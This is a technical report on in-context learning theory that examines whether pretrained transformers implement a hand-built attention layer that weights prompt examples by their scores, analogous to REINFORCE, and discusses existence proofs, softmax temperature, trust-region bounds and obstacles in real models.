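# Constructed and Learned Transformer Weights: Do Pretrained Models Implement Reward-Weighted Attention?

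## Background: attention, learning from a prompt, and three claims to keep apart

A transformer is a neural network that processes sequences, usually of text. Each position in the sequence takes in information from other positions through an operation called attention. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the design for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need*, and most large language models now use some version of it. These models can learn a task from a few examples in their prompt while their weights, the numbers set during training, stay fixed. This ability is called in-context learning.

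Researchers disagree about how in-context learning works inside a model. Some theorists study it by choosing a transformer's weights by hand and proving that, with those weights, it runs a known learning algorithm on the examples in its prompt. *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) does this for prompts in which every example has a score. The constructed weights give examples with better scores more influence, much as in REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning rule that changes the probability of each sampled output in proportion to its reward. It is a separate and harder question whether a language model trained on ordinary text does anything similar.

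### Hidden states and attention heads

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. The model's layers change this vector, and its value at any stage is the token's hidden state. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a residual stream at each position, which is the running sum of the original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. A layer reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, and writes to it by adding a vector. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into a probability for every possible next token.

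Attention layers move information between positions, and the feed-forward layers that alternate with them work on each position separately. An attention layer consists of several heads running in parallel, each with four matrices of its own. Write $h_i$ for the hidden state at position $i$. The head computes a query $q_i = W_Q h_i$ for the position that is receiving information, and a key $k_j = W_K h_j$ and a value $v_j = W_V h_j$ for each position that might supply it. The dot product $q_i \cdot k_j$ is a single number, from which the head derives a weight $a_{ij}$. It then adds up the values with those weights, multiplies the total by the output matrix $W_O$, and adds the result to the stream:

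$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

The condition $j \le i$ hides later tokens, since those are what the model has to predict.

The query and key matrices determine how much each position contributes, while the value and output matrices determine what it contributes. Elhage and colleagues point out that these two jobs are completely separable. Hand constructions depend on this because it allows one part of a token, such as its score, to set the attention weight while another part, such as its content, supplies the value.

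A trained model may be much less tidy than a constructed one. The largest version of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 96 layers with 96 heads each, or 9,216 heads in total, while a construction may need only one. The residual stream also has no privileged set of axes, so if it is rotated and every matrix that reads from or writes to it is rotated to match, the model behaves exactly as before. A trained model could therefore carry out the constructed computation with matrices that look nothing like the constructed ones.

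### Linear and softmax attention

Most language models use softmax attention, which exponentiates the dot products and divides by their total:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{r \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_r / \sqrt{d_k})}$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. If the entries of the query and key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, so longer keys tend to produce larger products. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large products push the softmax into regions where its gradient almost vanishes and training stalls. They divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$ to prevent this.

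Linear attention drops the exponential and the division and uses the raw product, $a_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j$. Stack all the tokens as the columns of a matrix $E$, and collect their queries, keys and values in the same way: $Q = W_Q E$, $K = W_K E$ and $V = W_V E$. The two kinds of layer, as Kaneko and Baldwin define them, then come to

$$\text{linear:}\quad E + W_O V K^\top Q$$

$$\text{softmax:}\quad E + W_O V\,\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(K^\top Q / \sqrt{d_k}\right)$$

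with the softmax taken over each column separately.

Proofs favour the linear form because it leaves only matrix multiplication to deal with.

Without the softmax, attention weights can be negative. Suppose a query's products with three keys are 2, 1 and −1. Linear attention uses these numbers as weights, so the head subtracts the third value from the stream. Softmax, leaving out the scaling, turns them into roughly 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035, which are all positive and sum to one. Adding ten to every product changes the linear weights to 12, 11 and 9 but leaves the softmax weights unchanged. Negative weights matter for any comparison with REINFORCE, which usually subtracts a baseline from the rewards so that below-average outputs get negative weight. A single softmax head cannot give one example a positive weight and another a negative one, because it can only average. For this reason, *From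 Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, likens it to a kernel smoother, a statistical method that predicts by averaging nearby data.

### Two kinds of prompt

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave the standard account of in-context learning in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, where they tested it in GPT-3. In their few-shot setting, the prompt contains worked examples, typically 10 to 100, followed by a new case for the model to complete. Given the very short prompt "cheese: fromage; bread: pain; apple:", a capable model continues with "pomme". Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether the model learns the task afresh from the prompt or recognises one from training. This report also leaves that open, and uses "in-context learning" to mean a change of behaviour in response to examples in the prompt, with the weights fixed.

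A prompt of scored examples, in Kaneko and Baldwin's format, instead lists texts with their scores in ascending order, such as 61 and then 78, and ends by requesting a new output with a higher score. The format follows *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which used language models to search for good solutions. At each step the model sees earlier attempts with their scores in ascending order and proposes new ones, which the researchers score and add to the prompt. *Revisiting OPRO* (2024), which repeated the method on smaller models, prints one of the prompts in full. The task is to find an opening sentence that helps a model answer arithmetic problems. An empty opening has a score of 40, "The answer is" has 51, and "Let's solve the problem" has 72.

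The translation prompt contains several inputs, each with its correct answer. The scored prompt contains one task and a few attempts at it, which may all be poor, with only a score to show how good each one is. The best output may well be missing from the prompt, so copying the top-scoring example is not enough. Ordinary few-shot prompts resemble supervised learning data, and theories about them compare in-context learning to supervised methods such as gradient descent on prediction error. Scored examples resemble reinforcement learning data, which is the reason for the comparison with REINFORCE. *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (Monea, Bosselut and colleagues, 2024) studied a similar case, in which models with 500 million to 70 billion parameters learned classification tasks within the prompt from rewards instead of labelled answers.

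### Pretraining, task-specific training and post-training

Pretraining adjusts a model's weights to improve its next-token predictions on a very large body of mostly natural text. Some of that text will contain lists of examples, and some may contain ratings, but nobody has arranged the corpus around either.

In task-specific training, by contrast, researchers train a transformer on sequences of the same problem they later test it on. To study linear regression, they generate a random linear function, show the model some inputs with their outputs, penalise its error on a further input, and repeat with a new function. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024) object to using the same name for the resulting ability and for language models' ability to learn from a prompt. A network trained only on input-output pairs followed by a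 query becomes specialised to that structure, whereas a language model's training data isn't guaranteed to have it.

Post-training follows pretraining and trains the model further on instructions, human preferences or rewards. The five open-weight models that Kaneko and Baldwin examined are all post-trained "Instruct" or "Think" versions. If such a model does weight examples by their scores, it could have learned to do so in either stage.

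### What an existence proof establishes

A construction is a set of transformer weights that someone has written down to prove that the architecture can run a given algorithm. To prove this, one multiplies out the matrices and checks that the result equals the algorithm's output. The proof shows that at least one setting of the weights works, which rules out the objection that attention is the wrong sort of operation for the algorithm. The construction also gives experimenters a definite mechanism to look for.

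It does not explain how to find those weights. The older universal approximation theorems for neural networks have the same gap. They show that even a shallow network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain as closely as desired, but, as *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models* (2026) notes, they do not indicate whether gradient descent will find the right parameters.

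Another reason not to read too much into a construction is that many different ones exist. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, a transformer can approximate the map from prompt to output for ridge regression, a nearest-neighbour rule, a few steps of gradient descent and a Bayesian average, among others. If the architecture can run all of these, showing that it can run one is no reason to think that a given model does.

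### Three claims

Take any learning algorithm that a transformer might run on its prompt. Three different things could be true of it:

1. The existence claim: some weights make a transformer run the algorithm.
2. The task-training claim: training a transformer on the task itself finds such weights.
3. The pretraining claim: training on ordinary text finds them.

Both claims about training depend on the existence claim, since training can only find weights that exist. The existence claim does not imply either claim about training, and decision trees, which involve no neural network, illustrate why.

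A decision tree applies one test to a case at each step and assigns a label after the last test. Suppose each case has three features, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, each either 0 or 1, and the correct label is 1 exactly when $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ (the XOR rule). A tree that tests $x_1$ and then $x_2$ can label every case correctly, so the existence claim holds for trees of depth two.

Widely used tree-growing programs such as CART are greedy, meaning that at each step they pick the question whose answer best separates the labels immediately. On XOR data, $x_1$ alone is useless, because half the labels are 1 whichever value it takes, and the same is true of $x_2$. Suppose a third feature, $x_3$, agrees with the label 60% of the time, and the tree may ask two questions. The greedy program asks about $x_3$ first, and its one remaining question can't raise accuracy above 60%, although asking about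 $x_1$ and then $x_2$ would classify every example correctly. *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025) proves more generally that on some data greedy trees do barely better than a coin toss, while a method that looks ahead is almost always right. *MotherTree* (2026) reports that trees fitted by gradient descent, which is not greedy in this sense, also fell short of an optimal-tree solver on a five-bit relative of XOR, even with no misleading features.

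We next replace the greedy program with one that tries every tree of depth two and keeps the most accurate. Trained on the XOR data, it finds the perfect tree, so the task-training claim holds. We then train the same program on a broader collection, in which the label equals $x_3$ in 90% of the cases, the other 10% are XOR cases as before, and a fourth feature marks which kind each case is. A tree that predicts $x_3$ is now right 96% of the time, and the XOR tree only 55%. The program therefore returns the $x_3$ tree, which is right on only 60% of the XOR cases, although only the data have changed.

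With three questions instead of two, the program would also succeed on the broad collection, because it could use the first to check the marker and then apply the rule for that kind of case. So the example gives no reason to expect pretraining to fail, since language models are very large and a prompt usually makes the kind of task clear. But whether broad training finds a particular algorithm depends on what lowers the loss on the training data and on the model's capacity, and a construction doesn't establish either.

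Transformers can show the same dependence on data. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, studied the problem of deciding whether two points in a network are connected. They proved that a simplified transformer with $L$ layers can solve it exactly when no two connected points are more than $3^L$ steps apart, which is nine steps for two layers. Transformers trained mostly on networks within that limit learned the exact algorithm, while those trained on networks beyond it learned a shortcut based on how many links each point has.

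Shen and colleagues separated the existence and task-training claims from the pretraining claim in two hypotheses about gradient descent, before anyone had proposed the REINFORCE version. Their Hypothesis 2 is that for a given task, there exist transformer weights with which in-context learning is equivalent to gradient descent. It covers both weights written by hand and weights learned through task-specific training. Hypothesis 1 concerns pretrained language models, and is that in-context learning is equivalent to gradient descent for any weights that result from pretraining and any well-defined task. They argue that most of the work explaining in-context learning by gradient descent shows Hypothesis 2 and not Hypothesis 1.

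The distinction seems right, but Hypothesis 1 is much stronger than the pretraining claim. It covers any pretrained weights and any task, so one model that behaves otherwise on one task refutes it. Shen and colleagues concede that it may be too strong and suggest that a more reasonable version would restrict the kind of task or the number of examples. So although their tests on a pretrained model went against the equivalence, narrower versions of the hypothesis could still be true.

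Kaneko and Baldwin call their construction an existence result and explicitly do not claim that pretrained transformers use those exact matrices. They also say that pretrained models "learn functionally similar mechanisms", which is a form of the pretraining claim. The proof does not support this claim, which depends on what trained models do and how close a resemblance "functionally similar" requires.

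## The hand-built attention layer that weights examples by reward

Kaneko and Baldwin start from a simplified prompt in which each earlier output is a single vector $y_i$ with $D$ entries. Its score $r_i$ is appended as one more entry, so example $i$ is the token $e_i = (y_i, r_i)$. The prompt has $N$ of these tokens, all for the same input, followed by a query token that marks where the next output will go. In Theorem 3.3, they show that one linear attention layer can add the score-weighted sum of the outputs, $\sum_i r_i y_i$, to the query's hidden state. They prove this by construction, as von Oswald and colleagues had done for a step of gradient descent.

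### The four matrices

The score should set the attention weight and the output vector should supply the content, so the query and key matrices keep only the score, and the value matrix only the output vector:

$$W_Q = W_K = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} I_D & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_O = \frac{\eta}{N} I_{D+1}$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and the zeros stand for blocks of zeros. For example, if $D = 2$, $W_K$ is a three-by-three matrix with a 1 in the bottom right corner and zeros elsewhere.

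Multiplying an example token by these matrices gives the key $(0, r_i)$ and the value $(y_i, 0)$. The query token has no score of its own, so Kaneko and Baldwin put a 1 in its score slot, which makes its query $(0, 1)$. The dot product of query and key is then exactly $r_i$. Linear attention uses that number as the weight, multiplies each value by it, adds up the results and scales the total by $\eta/N$:

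$$h \leftarrow h + \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i\, y_i$$

In this formula, $h$ is the vector part of the query token. The query token's score slot stays at 1 because every value has a zero there. The constant $\eta$ acts as a learning rate and $N$ as a batch size. The 1 in the query is a convenience, since any other positive constant would scale all the weights by the same factor, which $\eta$ could absorb.

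Kaneko and Baldwin leave one term out of the sum. Their definition of linear attention sums over every token, including the query token, whose product with itself is 1, so the layer would also add $(\eta/N)h$ to the hidden state. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids this in a comparable layer with a fixed mask that excludes the query token from the sum. The omission is harmless here because the missing term scales $h$ up slightly and does not change how the examples are weighted.

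Take three outputs with two entries each: $(1,0)$ with a score of 0.9, $(0,1)$ with 0.5, and $(-1,0)$ with 0.1. With $\eta = 1$, the layer adds

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\big[\,0.9\,(1,0) + 0.5\,(0,1) + 0.1\,(-1,0)\,\big] = (0.267,\ 0.167)$$

The worst output has a positive score, so it still pulls the hidden state towards itself. It only pulls less hard than the others.

### The softmax version

Theorem 3.4 carries the construction over to softmax attention. The dot products are again the scores, and the layer passes them through the softmax before it weights the examples:

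$$h \leftarrow h + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\exp(r_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j} \exp(r_j/\tau)}\, y_i$$

Kaneko and Baldwin call this Boltzmann-weighted aggregation, after the physics formula that gives a state's probability from its energy. The temperature $\tau$ comes from the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$ inside the softmax. A high temperature makes the weights nearly equal, and a low one gives almost all the weight to the best example. The factor $\eta/N$ no longer appears, so the output matrix must be the identity here.

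When $\tau$ is large compared with the differences between scores, the exponential is close to a straight line and each weight is roughly $\frac{1}{N}\big(1 + (r_i - \bar r)/\tau\big)$, where $\bar r$ is the mean score. The update then splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i y_i \;+\; \frac{1}{N\tau}\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)\, y_i$$

The first part is a plain average of the examples and does not depend on the scores. The second part uses the scores after subtracting their mean, even though they were not centred beforehand.

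### The match with REINFORCE

REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, trains a policy, meaning anything that assigns probabilities to possible outputs. It samples $N$ outputs $y_i$ for an input $x$, scores them, and changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta = \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_i (r_i - b)\, g_i$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient, with respect to $\theta$, of the log-probability that the policy gives to $y_i$. Moving the parameters in this direction makes $y_i$ more probable. The baseline $b$ is often the mean score. Subtracting a constant doesn't change the expected update, because the probabilities sum to one and so the gradients average to zero over the policy's own outputs. But it makes the update much less noisy.

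An attention layer leaves $\theta$ alone. To compare the two, Kaneko and Baldwin treat the hidden state $h$ as the thing to be adjusted, and assume a simple output layer in which the probability of an output is proportional to $\exp(h^\top M y)$ for some matrix $M$, the output map. Differentiating with respect to $h$ gives

$$\nabla_h \log P(y_i \mid h) = M(y_i - \mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the average of all possible output vectors, weighted by their current probabilities. Now write $\tilde r_i = r_i - \bar r$ for the centred scores and put this gradient into the REINFORCE rule:

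$$\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i \tilde r_i\, M(y_i - \mu) = \frac{\eta}{N} M\Big(\sum_i \tilde r_i\, y_i - \mu \sum_i \tilde r_i\Big) = \frac{\eta}{N} M \sum_i \tilde r_i\, y_i$$

The term with $\mu$ disappears because centred scores sum to zero. If $M$ is the identity and each token's score slot contains $\tilde r_i$ instead of $r_i$, what remains is exactly the update of Theorem 3.3 (Theorem 3.5). For raw scores or any other output map, Kaneko and Baldwin claim only a structural analogy.

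The requirement that $M$ be the identity is easier to drop than the requirement that scores be centred. $M$ is a fixed matrix, so whoever writes the weights can build it into $W_O$, and the layer then matches the REINFORCE formula for any $M$. With raw scores, however, the correct update contains a further term, $-\eta \bar r M\mu$, which depends on the probabilities of every output the model might produce. The attention layer receives only the examples, so it cannot compute this term.

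Even the exact match applies to a hidden state, not a trained policy. A REINFORCE step permanently changes the parameters and affects every later prompt, while the attention update lasts only as long as the examples are in the context. A step on the parameters would also move $h$, but generally in a different direction, because some entries of $h$ are more sensitive to the parameters than others. REINFORCE also requires outputs sampled from the current policy. Kaneko and Baldwin assume that the examples come from the model's own distribution, which holds for the first round. If the prompt then accumulates outputs over several rounds, as in the method of Yang and colleagues, most of them were sampled under earlier prompts and so come from different distributions.

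### Four updates for the same three examples

Suppose the three outputs above are the only ones the model can produce, $M$ is the identity, and $h$ starts at zero, so each output starts with a probability of one third. The table compares the weights, the update and the resulting probabilities. The last row uses a realistic head width, taken from the 7-billion-parameter model in the *Qwen Technical Report* (2023). That model has 4,096 hidden units and 32 heads, which gives 128 entries per head and a temperature of $\sqrt{128}$, or about 11.3.

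| Layer | Weights on best, middle, worst | Update | Probabilities afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, raw scores | 0.300, 0.167, 0.033 | (0.267, 0.167) | 40.1%, 36.3%, 23.5% |
| Linear, centred scores | 0.133, 0, −0.133 | (0.267, 0) | 42.5%, 32.6%, 24.9% |
| Softmax, $\tau = 1$ | 0.472, 0.316, 0.212 | (0.260, 0.316) | 37.7%, 39.9%, 22.4% |
| Softmax, $\tau = \sqrt{128}$ | 0.345, 0.333, 0.322 | (0.024, 0.333) | 30.1%, 41.1%, 28.8% |

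The centred row is the REINFORCE update. The raw linear layer gets the first coordinate right but adds a push of 0.167 towards the middling output. This error equals the term the layer can't compute.

Both softmax layers give the best output the largest weight, but the middle output still ends up the most probable. The best and worst outputs point in opposite directions, so their contributions largely cancel, while nothing opposes the middle one. At the realistic temperature, the best output ends up less probable than it was at the start. Averaging the examples without the scores would give it a probability of 29.4%, so using the scores raises its probability by less than one percentage point.

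That last result depends on the scale of the matrices. Multiplying the key matrix by 11.3 brings the temperature back to 1. Rescaling the scores also changes the result. If the prompt gave them as 90, 50 and 10 and the score slot held those numbers, the weights at $\tau = \sqrt{128}$ would be 0.971, 0.028 and 0.001, and the layer would practically copy the best example. The theorem holds at every temperature, so it covers everything from averaging the examples to copying one of them. It predicts little about behaviour unless we know how large the key-query products are.

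Moving the hidden state towards an output does not necessarily make that output more probable. Kaneko and Baldwin explicitly assume (3.2) that adding a positive multiple of $y_i$ to the hidden state raises the probability of $y_i$. This can fail even in the simple output layer. If a model is equally likely to produce $(1,0)$ and $(3,0)$, moving the hidden state towards $(1,0)$ favours $(3,0)$ more, and the probability of $(1,0)$ falls. They also assume (3.1) that prompts with high-scoring examples lead to better outputs than prompts with low-scoring ones. The matrix algebra uses neither assumption, but both are needed to draw conclusions from it about what a model will do. Assumption 3.1 is also close to what one would want the theory to explain.

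### The bound on the change in probabilities

Reinforcement learning can go wrong if one update changes the policy too much. Some methods therefore limit the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new policies, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, which is zero when they are identical. An update that stays within such a limit is said to stay in a trust region. Theorem 3.6 gives a limit of this kind for the constructed layer:

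$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot \mid h + \Delta h)\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid h)\big) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Lambda\,(\eta\, r_{\max}\, y_{\max})^2$$

Here $\Delta h$ is the update, $r_{\max}$ is the largest score in absolute value, and $y_{\max}$ is the length of the longest output vector.

The proof has two steps. Each of the $N$ terms in the sum has a length of at most $r_{\max}\, y_{\max}$, so the whole update can't be longer than $\eta\, r_{\max}\, y_{\max}$. The second step uses an exact formula for the divergence along the straight line from $h$ to $h + \Delta h$:

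$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \int_0^1 t\; \Delta h^\top F(h + t\,\Delta h)\, \Delta h \; dt$$

$F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply the output probabilities respond to a change in the hidden state. Replacing $F$ with $\Lambda$, its largest eigenvalue anywhere on the line, gives the bound.

With raw scores in the example, $\Lambda$ is $2/3$ and the bound is 0.27, while the actual divergence is 0.024. Most of the slack comes from the first step, which allows for the case where all the outputs point the same way and have the top score.

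The bound is correct, but it depends little on which output gets which score. The squared factor contains only the largest score. $\Lambda$ depends on all the scores, through the path of the update, but it hardly changes in the example. Shuffling the scores among the three outputs always leaves the bound at 0.27, and reversing the sign of every score, so that the layer favours the worst output, raises it only to 0.28. The bound also grows at least with the square of the scores' scale, so scoring out of 100 instead of out of 1 makes it at least 10,000 times larger if $\eta$ stays the same. A similar bound holds for the softmax version without the factor $r_{\max}$, because an average of the examples is never longer than the longest of them. A trust-region method limits its step to keep the divergence small, whereas this layer's step is bounded because its inputs are bounded.

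Kaneko and Baldwin write that the theorem does not show that in-context learning optimises an objective with a KL penalty, and that it does not rule out mode collapse, in which a model ends up producing nearly the same output every time. In their main result, Theorem 3.7, they present the REINFORCE match and the bound together as an analogy to a trust-region update. A corollary applies the bound to each round when the model's new outputs go back into the prompt. It limits the shift in each round but not the total shift, and it doesn't guarantee that the scores go up.

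### Scores and outputs in a real prompt

Kaneko and Baldwin "do not claim that pretrained transformers adopt this exact construction." In an appendix, they accept that language models do not literally implement it, since this would require specific patterns of zeros. The zeros are the smallest problem, because rotating the hidden states would remove them without changing what the layer does, while the assumptions about what the tokens contain are harder to remove.

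The construction puts an output and its score in the same token, but in Kaneko and Baldwin's prompts the score follows the text on a later line. A language model's hidden state at each position depends only on that token and earlier ones, so the hidden states over the text contain nothing about the score. The first position that could hold both is the score itself, and only if an earlier attention layer has copied the content of the text there. A real model would therefore need at least two attention layers, one to combine the pair $(y_i, r_i)$ and one to weight it.

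The construction also needs the score as a single clean number in its own slot. How language models represent numbers is in dispute. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that models doing addition represent numbers on a helix. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) also finds digit structure, but finds that the logarithm of a number accounts for much more of the geometry. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) has the most useful result for the construction. It finds that a linear readout from the hidden states of Mistral-7B recovers the logarithm of a number almost perfectly on artificial prompts ($R^2$ above 0.998), but much less precisely on numbers in scientific papers ($R^2$ of 0.51). Query and key matrices could use such a readout, so a rough score slot is plausible.

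Taking the logarithm of the scores would change the weights, though. Scores of 61 and 78 differ by 28%, but their base-2 logarithms, 5.93 and 6.29, differ by only 6%, so a linear head would weight the two examples almost equally. The higher-scoring example would still get more weight, but the weights would no longer be proportional to the rewards, and REINFORCE requires that they are.

A real prompt also contains many tokens that are not examples, including labels, instructions, and the words of the outputs. Linear attention gives no weight to a token with a zero in its score slot, but softmax attention gives it a weight of $\exp(0) = 1$ before normalization. If 1,000 such tokens are added to the three examples at $\tau = 1$, the examples together receive about 0.5% of the attention. To work in a real prompt, the head would need a second mechanism to find the positions that contain scores.

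The construction also represents each output as a single vector. An opening sentence for an arithmetic prompt has several tokens, each with its own hidden state at every layer, and the model writes a new sentence by choosing one token at a time from its vocabulary. The output layer in Theorem 3.5 instead chooses among complete outputs in one step. Kaneko and Baldwin pool the hidden states of multi-token final answers into one vector and report correlations within about 0.03 of the single-token case. This supports the measurement but doesn't explain how adding a weighted sum of sentence vectors at one position would guide the model through writing a better sentence.

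The simplified picture does allow for new outputs. If the model in the example could also produce $(2, 0)$, the centred update would raise its probability more than that of $(1, 0)$, even though $(2, 0)$ is not in the prompt. The new output is better only if quality keeps rising in that direction, which the construction does not take into account.

### Heads, layers and the number of examples

The value matrix in the construction passes on all $D$ entries of the output vector. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, a head's value has 128 entries, so one head can write at most a 128-dimensional part of a 4,096-dimensional vector. To copy the whole vector, all 32 heads of a layer would have to weight the examples identically. A head that copied only the part relevant to quality might work well enough, but it would no longer compute the sum in the theorem.

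The exact matrices also cannot work in some models because of a normalisation step. Qwen3, one of the model families that Kaneko and Baldwin tested, normalises every head's queries and keys before multiplying them, according to a comparison of its reference code with Llama's in *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026). This step, QK-norm, divides each vector by the root mean square of its entries and then applies learned scaling factors. A key of the form $(0, \dots, 0, r_i)$ has only one non-zero entry, so the division removes the size of $r_i$ and keeps only its sign. Scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 would all produce the same key, and the head would take a plain average. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a similar normalisation in OLMo 2, and Olmo 3, another of the tested families, largely follows OLMo 2's design, according to *Olmo 3* (2025).

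The normalisation rules out these particular matrices but not the mechanism, because putting a constant 1 in a second entry of every key repairs the construction. Normalisation then changes the key's length but preserves its angle, which still depends on the score. With 128 entries per head and no further scaling, the weights in the example become 0.923, 0.075 and 0.001, so this version nearly copies the best output, unlike the near-uniform weights in the table. *Theoretical Analysis of Hierarchical Language Recognition and Generation by Transformers* (2024) likewise extends a hand-built proof about a different task to cover QK-norm.

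The construction also fixes the number of examples by writing $\eta/N$ into $W_O$, whereas a real model uses the same weights whether the prompt has four examples or forty. If every example appears twice in the prompt, a layer built for $N = 3$ doubles its update to $(0.533, 0.333)$, although the prompt contains no new evidence. *Provable and Practical In-Context Policy Optimization for Self-Improvement* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a one-layer linear model with the same kind of output-and-score tokens, and resets a normalising factor to the current number of examples at every round. That works in a proof, but it means changing the layer from outside. Softmax attention adapts by itself because it divides by a total that grows with the number of examples, as *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (He, Pan and colleagues, 2025) also points out for regression. The $1/N$ in the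 theorem is therefore more natural for a softmax layer than for the theorem's own linear layer.

Some models also limit how far back a token can attend. In three out of every four layers of Olmo 3, the window is 4,096 tokens, so part of a long list of scored outputs would be out of reach in those layers.

Last, the REINFORCE match assumes that the updated hidden state goes straight into the output layer. In a model with dozens of layers, this is true only of the last one. If an earlier layer adds the reward-weighted sum, later layers transform the result, so the simple gradient no longer applies. The output map is also not the identity in practice. The first Qwen models use separate matrices to read tokens and to predict them, so the vector that represents a word in the prompt differs from the one that determines its probability as output. Building $M$ into $W_O$ solves this if one linear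 map converts every input vector into the matching output vector, but such a map is not guaranteed to exist when the vocabulary is much larger than the vector dimension.

### Where the centring could come from

Theorem 3.5 requires centred scores, but Kaneko and Baldwin use raw scores in their prompts. They acknowledge that the theorem gives no reason to think a model subtracts a baseline by itself, and they name no mechanism that would do this.

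Subtracting the mean at each example doesn't work, because the result is never negative and so no example would push the model away from itself. The prompts run from the lowest score to the highest and attention hides later tokens, so every example scores at least as high as the average of itself and the earlier examples. For the three scores 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the averages so far are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and the differences are 0, 0.2 and 0.4.

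The position that generates the new output can see all the scores, and there the sum can be rearranged:

$$\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)\, y_i = \sum_i r_i\, y_i \;-\; \bar r \sum_i y_i$$

One layer could compute the mean score at that position, and two heads in the next layer could compute the two sums on the right. This requires more than Theorem 3.3 provides, but it still uses only two layers of linear attention.

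Softmax attention allows a shorter construction. He et al. describe a pair of heads in which one attends most to the examples that resemble the query and the other to those that resemble it least. Subtracting the second output from the first cancels the plain average that both contain. In their regression problem this centres the inputs, but the same algebra works for scores. If one head uses $r_i$ and the other $-r_i$ at $\tau = 1$, half the difference between their outputs is $(0.260, 0)$, close to the REINFORCE update of $(0.267, 0)$. *Beyond Linear Attention* (2026) also uses two softmax heads in a hand-built layer, but for a different reinforcement-learning task, estimating how much reward a fixed policy will earn.

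Yu and colleagues include a baseline in the algorithm itself. Their update weights each earlier action by $r_s - \lambda$, where $\lambda$ is a constant they introduce to penalise actions the policy has already chosen often. Setting $\lambda = 0.5$ would reproduce the centred update in the example. But a constant can't adjust to the prompt, and 0.5 would make almost no difference to scores like 61 and 78. Yu and colleagues do not claim that a deployed language model is equivalent to their algorithm either.

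Centring also fails when the prompt contains only one example. Kaneko and Baldwin's pseudocode for repeated rounds includes only the latest output and its score, with the full history as an option. The mean of one score is the score itself, so the centred update is zero, and a softmax over one example gives it a weight of 1 however bad it is. Only the raw linear layer's update depends on the score. Their experiments avoid this problem by using eight examples, but how a pretrained model would centre the scores remains unexplained. If pretrained models do it with pairs of softmax heads, one head in each pair should attend most to the worst examples, and a search limited to heads that favour high scores would miss that head.

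## What counts as a trained model using the same mechanism

"Functionally similar" could describe a close resemblance or a very loose one. A trained model could match the constructed layer at any of four levels, from the strictest to the loosest:

1. Identical weights: the model contains the four constructed matrices, entry by entry.
2. Equivalent weights: the model's matrices differ from the constructed ones only in ways that leave the computation intact, such as a rotated basis or a division of the work among several heads and layers.
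3. Same causal structure: some part of the model plays the role of each variable in the algorithm, so that replacing its value has the effect one would calculate from the algorithm.
4. Same behaviour: the model's outputs depend on the prompt in the same way as the algorithm's outputs, whatever happens in between.

A match at one level implies a match at every looser level, but not at the stricter ones. For example, two programs can return the same answers through different steps, and two sets of matrices can carry out the same steps with no entries in common.

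### Zeros depend on the basis, but rank does not

A head uses its query and key matrices only through the dot product of a query and a key. If $e_q$ is the query token and $e_i$ an example, this product is $e_q^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, e_i$, so only the combined matrix $B = W_Q^\top W_K$ matters. In the construction, $B$ has a 1 in the bottom right corner and zeros everywhere else. Take the smallest case, with one entry for the output and one for the score, and rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

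$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The layer computes the same thing as before, but the zeros are gone. The matrix still has rank one because each row is a multiple of the other. Any change of basis preserves the rank, since an invertible matrix $S$ turns $B$ into $S^{-\top} B\, S^{-1}$, and multiplying by invertible matrices never changes the rank.

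Here, rank one means that the attention weight depends on each example through a single number. The product of the value and output matrices multiplies the output vector by $\eta/N$ and sends the score to zero, so the head does not copy the direction that sets its attention weights. This property, like rank, does not depend on the basis.

Counting zeros therefore tests only for identical weights, which limits what Shen and colleagues' measurement of the sparsity of LLaMA's weights can show. Rank is a better test, but not in the strict sense. A trained head with 128 entries per key can have any rank up to 128, and small leftovers from training would give almost any head full rank. An experimenter would instead check whether one direction of $B$ is much stronger than the rest, using only the hidden states that occur at score positions, because the same head may have other functions on other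 text. Even a clear rank-one result would not show that the mechanism is the same, since a head that attends only to line breaks also has rank one.

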